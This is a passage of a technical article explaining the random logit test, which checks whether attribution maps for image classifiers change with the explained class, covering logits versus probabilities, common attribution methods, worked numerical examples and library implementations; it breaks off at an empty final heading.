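# The random logit test: whether attribution maps are specific to the predicted class

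## Attribution maps and the class they explain

An attribution map is an array that scores each feature of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by its importance to one chosen output of a model. Researchers also call it a saliency map and usually draw it as a heatmap over the image. Such maps can expose a classifier that relies on the wrong features. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case in which a model separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The random logit test checks whether an attribution method's map changes when the method explains a different class on the same image.

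### Logits and probabilities

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, and in most of the networks that matter here it then sets every negative result to zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The final layer omits that step and outputs one raw score per class, the logit. A network trained on the standard ImageNet photographs has 1,000 logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

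$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "car" become probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A map of a logit, however, can change when the same term is added to every logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a classifier by adding a term that depends on one corner of the network's last pooling layer. The probabilities and their maps did not change, but the maps of the logits were badly distorted.

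Most methods explain the logit rather than the probability. One reason comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). To generate images typical of a class, they maximised the logit, because an image can reach a high probability for one class merely by lowering the scores of the others. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer when gradients vanish. The choice matters for class sensitivity, the degree to which a map changes with the class, because a probability, unlike a logit, already includes the scores of all the other classes.

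An attribution map explains the score of one class, called the target class, which in practice is usually the class the model predicted. Each class score is a different function of the same pixels, so which pixels matter depends on the class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, show this with a photograph of a family. Their map for "couple" highlights the two adults, while their map for "father" falls mostly on the child. This led them to suspect that the classifier's "father" score depends heavily on a child being present. Without its label, the second map would be easy to misread.

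### How the common methods build a map

Gradient-based methods start from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues used this derivative directly, taking the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box* that this product approximates how much the score would change if the pixel were set to zero.

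Both methods break down where the score has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ gets no importance, although nothing else could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (for images, often a black one) to the actual input:

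$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average derivative along the line is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives an attribution of 1, equal to the rise in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference in score between input and baseline, a property called completeness.

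Software computes a gradient by passing a signal backwards from the logit to the pixels, one layer at a time. Modified backpropagation changes the rules of this backward pass. Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), follows the gradient but also sets every negative value of the signal to zero at each ReLU. This gives crisp pictures, though Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

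Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the class score as "relevance" and distributes it backward through the neurons, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels, keeping the total constant. There are several LRP rules. The most basic one gives the same map as gradient times input in ordinary ReLU networks, so Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, count that rule as gradient-based. Another, the z+ rule, passes back only positive contributions.

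Excitation Backprop, the method that produced the "father" map, scores neurons using a random walk that starts at the class's output neuron and moves down the network only along connections with non-negative weights. A neuron's importance is the probability that the walk passes through it. Sixt and colleagues class this as another use of the z+ rule.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. DeepLIFT passes these differences back through the network so that the contributions add up to the difference in the score between the two inputs. It is designed to give a signal even where the gradient is zero, and it can treat positive and negative contributions separately without discarding either.

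Grad-CAM is activation-based: it works from the activations of a late layer and never carries the signal down to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, where each channel $A^k$ is a coarse grid of activations that still roughly follows the layout of the image. They average the gradient of the class logit over each channel to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and the map is

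$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The class affects the map only through the weights. For VGG-16, which many of these experiments use, the grid is 14 by 14, so the map has to be enlarged to the size of the image and looks like a soft blob.

Occlusion is a perturbation-based method that needs no access to the inside of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

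### A classifier with three features

Suppose a linear classifier takes an input with three features, $x = (2, 1, 1)$, and each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and no bias term. The logit for class $k$ is the sum of the products $w_{k,i}\,x_i$. Its derivative with respect to feature $i$ is $w_{k,i}$, so the gradient-times-input map for class $k$ is the elementwise product $w_k \odot x$.

| Class | Weights | Map (weights × input) | Logit | Probability |
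|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 2, −1) | (2, 2, −1) | 3 | 0.72 |
| dog | (1, −2, 2) | (2, −2, 2) | 2 | 0.27 |
| car | (−1, 0, 1) | (−2, 0, 1) | −1 | 0.01 |

Each class has its own map, whose values sum to that class's logit. The second feature raises the "cat" logit, lowers the "dog" logit and has no effect on the "car" logit. The first feature adds 2 to the "cat" and "dog" logits, so correct maps for two classes can give the same value to some features.

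Several other methods give the same numbers here, including Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, the basic LRP rule, and single-feature occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and measures the fall in the logit. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to the way people walk, starts from this same decomposition and presents LRP as its extension to non-linear models. The methods give different numbers for a deep network, because no single weight connects a pixel to a class.

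### Why a map is hard to check

Anyone can verify a linear model's map by hand, but a deep network has no known correct map to check against. Wang and colleagues note that an image with $d$ pixels needs $d$ importance values, while the model outputs one score, and infinitely many sets of values add up to that score. Bach and colleagues made a similar point about their own method with a deliberately bad rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Applied to the "cat" row above, the rule gives (1.2, 1.2, 0.6). These values still add up to 3, but the third feature, which lowered the cat score, now appears as evidence for a cat.

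An attribution map is supposed to describe the model, so checking whether it falls on the object does not establish whether it is correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that truly determine a label from the features that a given model uses, which may differ if the model learned the wrong thing. For example, a map that highlights the snow behind a husky may describe the classifier accurately, even though snow is not part of what makes a dog a husky. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial images of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class, so any importance assigned to the background is clearly a mistake. With photographs, nobody can guarantee that the background is uninformative.

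Another approach is to alter the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score could fall simply because the altered images may look unlike anything in the training data. They said they could not think of an empirical check that would separate such artefacts from faults in the model or the attribution method. Evaluation is still unsettled. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects how the model computes its output, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the fact that current criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

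For a long time, many people judged attribution maps almost entirely by eye. A heatmap that traces the outline of a bird is persuasive when the model has predicted "bird", but an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model and no training data, also traces that outline.

### The parameter randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built the first widely used sanity check around that worry. They compared the maps of several popular methods with the output of an edge detector and found some of them strikingly similar to it. Their parameter randomisation test checks a minimal requirement. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace those weights.

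Adebayo and colleagues first computed a map on the trained network. They then replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values, computed the map again on the same image, and measured how similar the two maps were. In the cascading version of the test, they went on to randomise the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

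The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps did not change on any of the networks, no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. A method that produces much the same map for a working model and a randomized one would be of little help in debugging.

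Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. Their maps still visibly showed the bird after several stages of randomisation, and a rank correlation that ignored the signs of the values stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the bird remained visible because these methods multiply by the input, which makes the image's structure appear in the map regardless of the gradient.

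They also showed that the architecture alone can produce outlines. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active, and that pattern changes at edges even when the weights are random.

The test quickly became routine, and researchers still run it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the cascading version to 565 ImageNet photographs, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses a shorter form as a complementary check while acknowledging published criticism of it. But passing the test is weak evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still give its user no useful information.

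The test also keeps the target class fixed while it changes the network, so it doesn't directly measure how a map changes when the class does. Selvaraju and colleagues had already compared maps for different classes in 2016, using a photograph of a cat and a dog. Their Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covered the cat and their map for "boxer" covered the dog, but the two Guided Backpropagation maps were nearly identical. They judged this by eye. Four years later, Sixt and colleagues measured the difference by keeping the trained weights and comparing the map for an image's true class with the map for a random logit.

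## How the random logit test is run

### Where the test came from

Researchers noticed the problem before anyone had a standard test for it. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi saw that some backpropagation methods give much the same picture whichever output they explain. In 2018 Nie, Zhang and Patel reported and measured similar behaviour, and argued that Guided Backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image instead of explaining the decision. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of metrics for explanations, lists the 2018 paper as the earliest of five that compare maps for different classes of the same input.

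Sixt and colleagues list six papers besides theirs that had, by 2020, noted a lack of class sensitivity in at least one modified backpropagation method, and there may have been more. They criticize these papers for proposing ways to improve class sensitivity without finding the correct reason for its absence. They began their own investigation when an anonymous reviewer of a different paper encouraged them to report sanity-check results.

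They also suggest why so few users had noticed that the maps ignore the class. Users have no correct map to compare against, so they can easily blame the network for a strange explanation. The standard image datasets show one kind of object per picture, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. In some applications, ignoring the class may do little harm. Their example is Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features are enough to predict the disease and the image contains no evidence for another class.

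Their paper describes the random logit test in only three sentences. They compared the true-class map with the random-logit map using SSIM, an image-similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They expected maps of different logits to look different because the logits determine which class the network predicts. On 200 validation images, one group of methods scored very close to 1.

### The procedure

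The test needs a trained classifier, an attribution method and a set of images. It runs as follows.

1. Fix the model $f$ and an image $x$. Neither changes during the test.
2. Choose the target class $t$ and compute its map.
3. Draw a comparison class $c$ at random from all the other classes.
4. Compute the map for $c$ with the same method and the same settings.
5. Normalise both maps if the similarity measure depends on their scale.
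6. Score how similar the two maps are.
7. Repeat for the other images and average the scores.

If $\Phi(x, f, k)$ is the map that the method gives for class $k$, the score over $N$ images and $C$ classes is

$$\mathrm{RL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}\big(\Phi(x_i, f, t_i),\ \Phi(x_i, f, c_i)\big), \qquad c_i \text{ drawn uniformly from } \{1,\dots,C\}\setminus\{t_i\}$$

A lower score counts as better. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, define the test by the term inside the sum, which gives one score per image. They use the predicted class as the target and replace SSIM with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. They chose this correlation to make the scores comparable with those of their parameter randomisation test, which also uses it.

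"The same settings" in step 4 includes any randomness inside the attribution method. For example, some methods average the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. If the two maps use different noise, they will differ a little even when the method's output does not depend on the class, and the score will look better than it should.

For step 5, Hedström and colleagues divide each map by the square root of its average squared value, which puts maps of very different magnitude on a common scale. This has no effect on a rank correlation, because dividing every pixel by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. But SSIM depends on scale, so a user who skips the step may mistake a difference in overall strength for a difference in pattern.

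### A worked example

Take an image with four pixels and a classifier with four classes, and suppose that "cat" is the target. Cosine similarity is a convenient measure for such small maps. It multiplies the maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two maps:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

Suppose the method gives the map (2, 2, 1, 0) for "cat", and the randomly chosen class is "dog", whose map is (2, 1, 2, 0). The products of the matching values add up to 4 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 8. Each map has length 3, since the squares of its values add up to 9. The similarity is therefore 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89, so the method's maps seem to depend very little on the class.

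The draw could have gone differently:

| Comparison class | Map | Similarity to the "cat" map |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 2, 0) | 0.89 |
| car | (0, 1, 2, 2) | 0.44 |
| ship | (0, −1, 2, 2) | 0 |

With "ship" as the comparison class, the same method on the same image scores 0 and looks fully class-sensitive. The scores from all three possible draws average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so one draw gives very little information about one image.

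### How many draws and how many images

Averaging several draws per image reduces this noise. The standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of draws, so nine independent draws would bring 0.36 down to 0.12. When there are few classes, it is simpler to compare the target with every other class. A classifier of handwritten digits has only nine other classes, so nine extra maps remove the randomness. For ImageNet, this takes 999 extra maps per image, which is a lot of computation even for a gradient method and impractical for a method like occlusion, which runs the network many times for each map.

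Averaging over images also helps. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between images in their true average similarity, and $\sigma_w^2$ the typical variance between draws on a single image. With $N$ independent images and $m$ draws on each, the variance of the final score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

More draws per image reduce only the second term, while more images reduce both. One draw per image can therefore be enough to judge a method over a whole dataset, but not to support claims about a particular image.

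The example notebook of Quantus, an open-source Python library of explanation metrics, applies the test to gradient maps from ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet classifier. The 20 scores, one per image, range from 0.28 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard error of the mean is about 0.03, and 200 images with the same spread would reduce it to about 0.01. Because each image has only one score, we can't tell how much of the spread comes from differences between the images and how much from the random choice of the other class. A score of 0.82 is therefore not enough to conclude that the method fails on that image.

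The individual scores, or at least their spread, are also worth reporting along with the mean, because the same mean can result from very different faults. A mean of 0.5 may come from a method whose maps for the two classes are moderately similar on every image, or from one that gives identical maps on half the images and unrelated maps on the rest.

### Other choices the user makes

**True or predicted class.** Sixt and colleagues explained the true class, although Dembinsky and colleagues describe the original test as starting from the top prediction. Hedström and colleagues explain the predicted class. The two conventions agree whenever the classifier is right. When it is wrong, the true class may have a low logit, and its map then explains a score that did not decide the output. The predicted class is the more natural choice for someone who wants to know whether the maps they look at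 are specific to the prediction. With two classes the choice doesn't matter, because both conventions compare the same pair of maps.

The choice of comparison class is a bigger question, because a random class may be closely related to the target class or unrelated to it.

As its name suggests, the random logit test is meant for methods that explain logits. A user who explains softmax probabilities instead can get odd results, most clearly with two classes. The two probabilities add up to one, so their gradients are exact opposites. For the same model and method, the cosine similarity between the maps is then −1, the best possible score, if the maps keep their signs, and 1, the worst possible score, if the user takes absolute values first.

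That example also shows that the rule that lower is better is ambiguous for negative scores. Hedström and colleagues say that low values are desirable because they indicate uncorrelated maps, but uncorrelated maps score about 0. A score of −1 means that the maps mark the same pixels equally strongly but with opposite signs.

A method that fails the test can produce two maps with the same pattern but opposite signs. The z+ rule does this when the target logit is positive and the comparison logit is negative, because its backward pass starts from the value of the explained logit. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising weights also flipped the sign of some maps, so they computed SSIM for the inverted map as well and kept the higher value. They describe this precaution only for parameter randomisation, but it also makes sense for the random logit test when the question is whether a method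 has merely flipped the sign of the same map.

### Quantus and Xplique

Two open-source libraries include the test. In Quantus, it is named Random Logit. The call in the Quantus example notebook takes the model, a batch of images, a batch of class labels, the number of classes and a similarity function, which the notebook sets to SSIM. It also takes the function that computes the maps, because the test has to produce a second map for a class chosen at random when it runs. Many other metrics can use maps that the user has already computed. The labels set the target class and can be either true labels or predictions. The library prints a warning that the result is likely to be sensitive to the similarity function.

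Xplique's *Random Logit Metric* follows Sixt and colleagues more closely. According to its documentation, it uses SSIM to compare the attribution map for the true class with the map for one other class drawn at random. The documented score range is −1 to 1, with lower values better. Labels must be one-hot, meaning that each is a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the class. Passing one-hot predictions instead of the true labels would make the predicted class the target.

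Xplique sets a default random seed of 42 for drawing the comparison classes. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but the result still depends on which classes were drawn. Fixing the seed is most useful for comparing two attribution methods, because both can be tested on the same pairs of classes and neither benefits from an easier set.

| Version | Target class | Similarity measure | Result |
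|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | true label | SSIM | SSIM, on 200 images |
| Hedström and colleagues | predicted class | Spearman's rank correlation | one score per image |
| Quantus, example notebook | label supplied by the user | SSIM | one score per image |
| Xplique | true label | SSIM | mean over the dataset |

All four are called "random logit", but their scores are not interchangeable. A rank correlation of 0.5 and an SSIM of 0.5 describe different relations between two maps, and neither library sets a passing threshold. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the author also states the target, the similarity measure and the treatment of signs.

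### Where the test sits among evaluation metrics

Quantus sorts its metrics into six categories. The Randomisation category contains only the random logit test and the parameter randomisation test. Hedström and colleagues describe it as measuring how far explanations deteriorate as randomness enters the evaluation. That description fits the parameter randomisation test well, since a network with random weights has no meaningful behaviour left to explain. It fits the random logit test less well, because the map for a random class may be a good explanation of a different score.

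Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and sorted the metrics in them into 41 groups. They place the random logit test in Output Contrastivity, along with tests that compare the most likely class with the least likely one, or the two classes of a binary classifier. They label this group "Model Observation" because its tests use the model's outputs without altering the model or the input, but they put parameter randomisation in a group of its own under "Model Intervention".

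The review also assigns each group to a quality that an explanation should have. It debatably places Output Contrastivity under plausibility (agreement with human expectations) rather than fidelity (reflecting the model's true reasoning). According to the review's companion website, run by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), plausibility covers expectations about how a method behaves as well as what its maps look like. For example, people expect the evidence for "car" to be in a different place from the evidence for "dog".

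Sixt and colleagues justified the test differently, arguing that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully, whatever people expect to see. By this reasoning, a bad result is evidence about fidelity. How the test is classified matters because Dembinsky and colleagues treat fidelity as the foundation of any evaluation and say that plausibility does not establish whether an explanation is reliable. A reader who relied only on their table might consider the random logit test optional.

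### How it differs from parameter randomisation

In the notation above, the random logit test compares $\Phi(x, f, t)$ with $\Phi(x, f, c)$, so only the class being explained changes. Parameter randomisation keeps the class the same but replaces $f$ with a randomised network $\tilde f$, comparing $\Phi(x, f, t)$ with $\Phi(x, \tilde f, t)$.

For plain gradients the two are closely related at the top of the network. The final layer computes each logit as $S_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the layer below, $w_k$ the weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ a constant. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the pixels, the gradient map for class $k$ is

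$$\nabla_x S_k = J^{\top} w_k$$

The random logit test replaces $w_t$ with $w_c$, the learned weights of another class. Randomising only the final layer replaces $w_t$ with random numbers. Both tests leave $J$ unchanged and check whether changing the final-layer vector changes the attribution map, so it is unsurprising that Sixt and colleagues found the same division between methods in both experiments. The similarity ends once randomisation reaches the lower layers, because $J$ then changes too.

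Parameter randomisation requires more choices than the random logit test: which layers to randomise, in what order, and how to combine the results. Hedström and colleagues average the correlation over all layers, while Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric* by default randomises the top 25% of layers progressively. Parameter randomisation also takes more computation when it covers the whole network. The 17-stage version that Adebayo and colleagues ran on Inception v3 needs 18 maps for each image, while the random logit test with one draw needs two. Because the random logit test doesn't change the weights, its result applies directly to the model the user wants to explain.

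A method can pass either the random logit test or the parameter randomisation test and fail the other. For example, a method could ignore the requested class and always return the gradient of the sum of all the logits. It would pass parameter randomisation, because its maps depend on the learned weights and change when random numbers replace them. It would fail the random logit test with a score of exactly 1, because its maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical. A program that returned a fixed, distinct picture for each class name would do well on the random logit test but fail parameter randomisation, because its output doesn't depend on the network.

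## When a faithful map should change with the class

Spelled out, the reason that Sixt and colleagues gave for expecting different maps has three steps.

1. The scores of two classes are different functions of the same input.
2. A faithful map reflects the function it explains.
3. The maps of the two classes should therefore differ noticeably.

Step 1 is safe for any trained classifier, and step 2 is close to a definition. The weak point is the word "noticeably", because two different functions can respond to an image in almost the same way. If the "dog" logit were always 5 lower than the "cat" logit, both would have the same gradient on every image. Completeness doesn't help much. If two logits rose by 3 and by 2, their maps couldn't be equal, but one could still be two thirds of the other at every pixel, which would give them a cosine similarity of 1.

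How much two faithful maps should differ therefore depends on the model, the image and the pair of classes. In some cases, a correct method should score badly on the test.

### A component that every logit shares

Suppose a linear classifier has three features and two classes, with weights (10, 1, 0) for class A and (10, 0, 1) for class B. The gradient map of a linear logit is its weight vector, so the cosine similarity of the two maps is 100/101, or 0.99. A second classifier has weights (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and its maps have a similarity of 0. Yet the two classifiers give identical probabilities for every input, because the first feature adds the same amount to both logits and softmax depends only on their difference, which is $x_2 - x_3$ in both classifiers. For the input (1, 2, 1), the logits are 12 and 11 in the first classifier and 2 and 1 in the second, and both give class A a probability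 of 0.73.

Other shared terms give other scores. All four classifiers below make the same predictions:

| Weights for A | Weights for B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, ½, −½) | (0, −½, ½) | −1 |

All of these maps are correct. In the first classifier, feature 1 has ten times the weight of any other feature in each logit, and a faithful map of either logit has to show that. The random logit test would still produce four different results for the plain gradient, even though the gradient is exact for linear models.

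The same thing can happen in a deep network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function $g$ of the image to every logit. The predictions and the training loss stay the same, but every gradient map moves by the same amount:

$$\nabla_x (S_k + g) = \nabla_x S_k + \nabla_x g$$

If $\nabla_x g$ is large, all the maps look like $\nabla_x g$. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks the linear case numerically with 10 classes and 1,000 random hidden states. Each of its 100 rewritten final layers combined a change of coordinates with a shared vector added to every class's weights. No probability changed by more than about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

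*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* applies Grad-CAM to an altered VGG19 network. On a photograph with a soccer ball, the logit maps for "soccer ball" and "maze" both highlighted the upper left corner, while the probability map for "maze" highlighted the lines drawn on the grass. Grad-CAM would probably fail the random logit test on this network, even though its maps accurately reflect the logits.

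That network was built deliberately, and it is less clear that ordinary training would produce anything like it. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training doesn't encourage a classifier to link equal shifts of all its logits to features of the image, because softmax cancels such shifts. Training therefore neither removes a component shared by all the logits nor encourages one to form.

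A short calculation suggests that the class weight vectors $w_k$ in the final layer of an ordinary network have almost no component in common. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* derives that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to logit $k$ is $P_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so a step of plain gradient descent changes the weight vectors by amounts that also sum to zero. The average weight vector therefore stays at its random initial value, which is usually close to zero. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further.

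Suppose the average is exactly zero. The gradient map for class $k$ is $J^{\top} w_k$, so the maps of all $C$ classes add up to zero too and can't all point the same way. If they also have equal lengths, the average cosine similarity between the target's map and the other maps is

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For 1,000 classes this is about −0.001. This supports step 3, because it means that on a typical ImageNet classifier, signed gradient maps for the target and a random class should have little in common on average. The result also holds for gradient times input, under the same assumption about lengths, but not for maps that drop the signs or the negative values. To check for a shared component, a user can compute the gradient of the average logit with one more backward pass and compare its size with the gradients of single logits.

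### Two classes

With two classes, the calculation gives −1 instead of nearly 0, and the test stops being useful for many methods.

The clearest case is the one already mentioned, a map of probabilities. By the chain rule, the gradient of a softmax probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit gradients:

$$\nabla_x P_t = P_t \sum_k P_k\,(\nabla_x S_t - \nabla_x S_k)$$

With only A and B, this becomes

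$$\nabla_x P_A = P_A P_B\,(\nabla_x S_A - \nabla_x S_B) = -\nabla_x P_B$$

For the input (1, 2, 1), the map for the probability of A is (0, 0.20, −0.20) in all four classifiers in the table, and the map for B has the same values with opposite signs. The similarity between the two maps is −1 when signs are kept and 1 when absolute values are used. Both results are correct, because any change that raises the probability of A lowers the probability of B by the same amount, so the same features matter for both.

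Switching to logits may not help, because the logit gradients are also exact opposites if the two weight vectors average to zero, as in the last row of the table. For a network that only separates "tumour" from "no tumour", a faithful method that shows absolute values should therefore produce two nearly identical maps, so a score close to 1 is not evidence against the method in that setting.

### Related classes

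Two dog breeds both have fur, ears and a muzzle, so a classifier may use the same pixels to raise both logits. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) starts from the observation that features that matter for one class may also matter for others, so an explanation of a single class can miss what distinguishes it from the others.

The weights (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) would be sensible for two terrier breeds if the first feature stood for wiry fur. The fur is part of the evidence for both breeds because it raises their logits but not the logit for trucks. Removing it from the terrier logits would change the predictions. Faithful maps for the two breeds should therefore be almost the same, differing only in the details that tell the breeds apart.

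*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) counts 120 dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The organisers had replaced 90 other categories with breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs. With either count, a random comparison class for a picture of a dog is another breed about 12% of the time (119/999 or 117/999). *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) groups 26 terriers together, so a terrier's comparison class is another terrier in about 2.5% of draws.

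These pairs can distort the score of a single image but hardly affect the average. The validation set has 50 images per class, so about 12% of its images show dogs. Both classes in a pair are dogs about 1.4% of the time, or roughly three pairs in a sample of 200 images. If those three pairs scored 1 and all the others 0.5, the mean would be 0.51. Even if every ImageNet class belonged to a family of 120 lookalikes, the mean would be only 0.56.

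Some datasets, such as CUB-200 with its 200 species of bird, consist entirely of related classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on CUB-200 with a VGG-16 network. They picked images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. The logit maps for the two most likely species looked much the same, and differed mostly in how strong the positive and negative areas were. On CUB-200 the randomly chosen class is always another bird, so a similarity that would be suspicious on ImageNet may be normal.

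### Explaining a logit or a probability

Explaining probabilities removes the shared component, because each term in the formula for $\nabla_x P_t$ is a difference between two logit gradients, and anything common to all the gradients cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM maps before the final ReLU. In its example, a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the map for the "tiger cat" logit also highlights the dog, while the map for the "tiger cat" probability does not. Similarly, when Eriksson and colleagues explained probabilities instead of logits for their bird images, the maps for the two leading species became almost complementary.

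*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* offers another argument, that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients. It adds that, when the prediction is right, the gradient of the correct class's probability captures a pixel's whole effect on the loss, while doing this with logits would take the gradients of all of them.

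The main drawback of explaining the probability is that its gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident. Cai gives the example of a ResNet-18 that recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the logit but not when applied to the probability. Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. This keeps the map from vanishing, but including the logit brings back any component shared across classes.

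Probabilities create another problem for the random logit test in particular. Suppose the network is fairly sure of the target $t$, the runner-up $r$ has most of the remaining probability, and the randomly drawn class $c$ has almost none. The two gradients are then approximately

$$\nabla_x P_t \approx P_t P_r\,(\nabla_x S_t - \nabla_x S_r), \qquad \nabla_x P_c \approx P_c\,(\nabla_x S_c - \nabla_x S_t)$$

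The target's logit gradient appears in both probability maps, with opposite signs. If the three logit gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles, the logit maps of $t$ and $c$ have a cosine similarity of 0, but the probability maps have a similarity of −0.5. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the shared gradient then makes the two maps look more alike. Neither effect depends on how well the attribution method separates classes.

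Researchers disagree about which score suits which method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses Grad-CAM and its relatives to explain probabilities, and gradient and integration-based methods to explain logits. This reverses the advice in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* The benchmark paper also observes that probability and logit maps differ less as the number of classes grows. Eriksson and colleagues found little visible difference when one class dominated, and suggest that the contributions of the other classes largely cancel out. That fits the calculation above, in which the gradients of all the logits sum to roughly zero.

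Logits seem the better default for the random logit test on a network with many classes, because the score is easier to interpret. That advantage disappears if the gradient of the average logit is large.

### Which class to compare with

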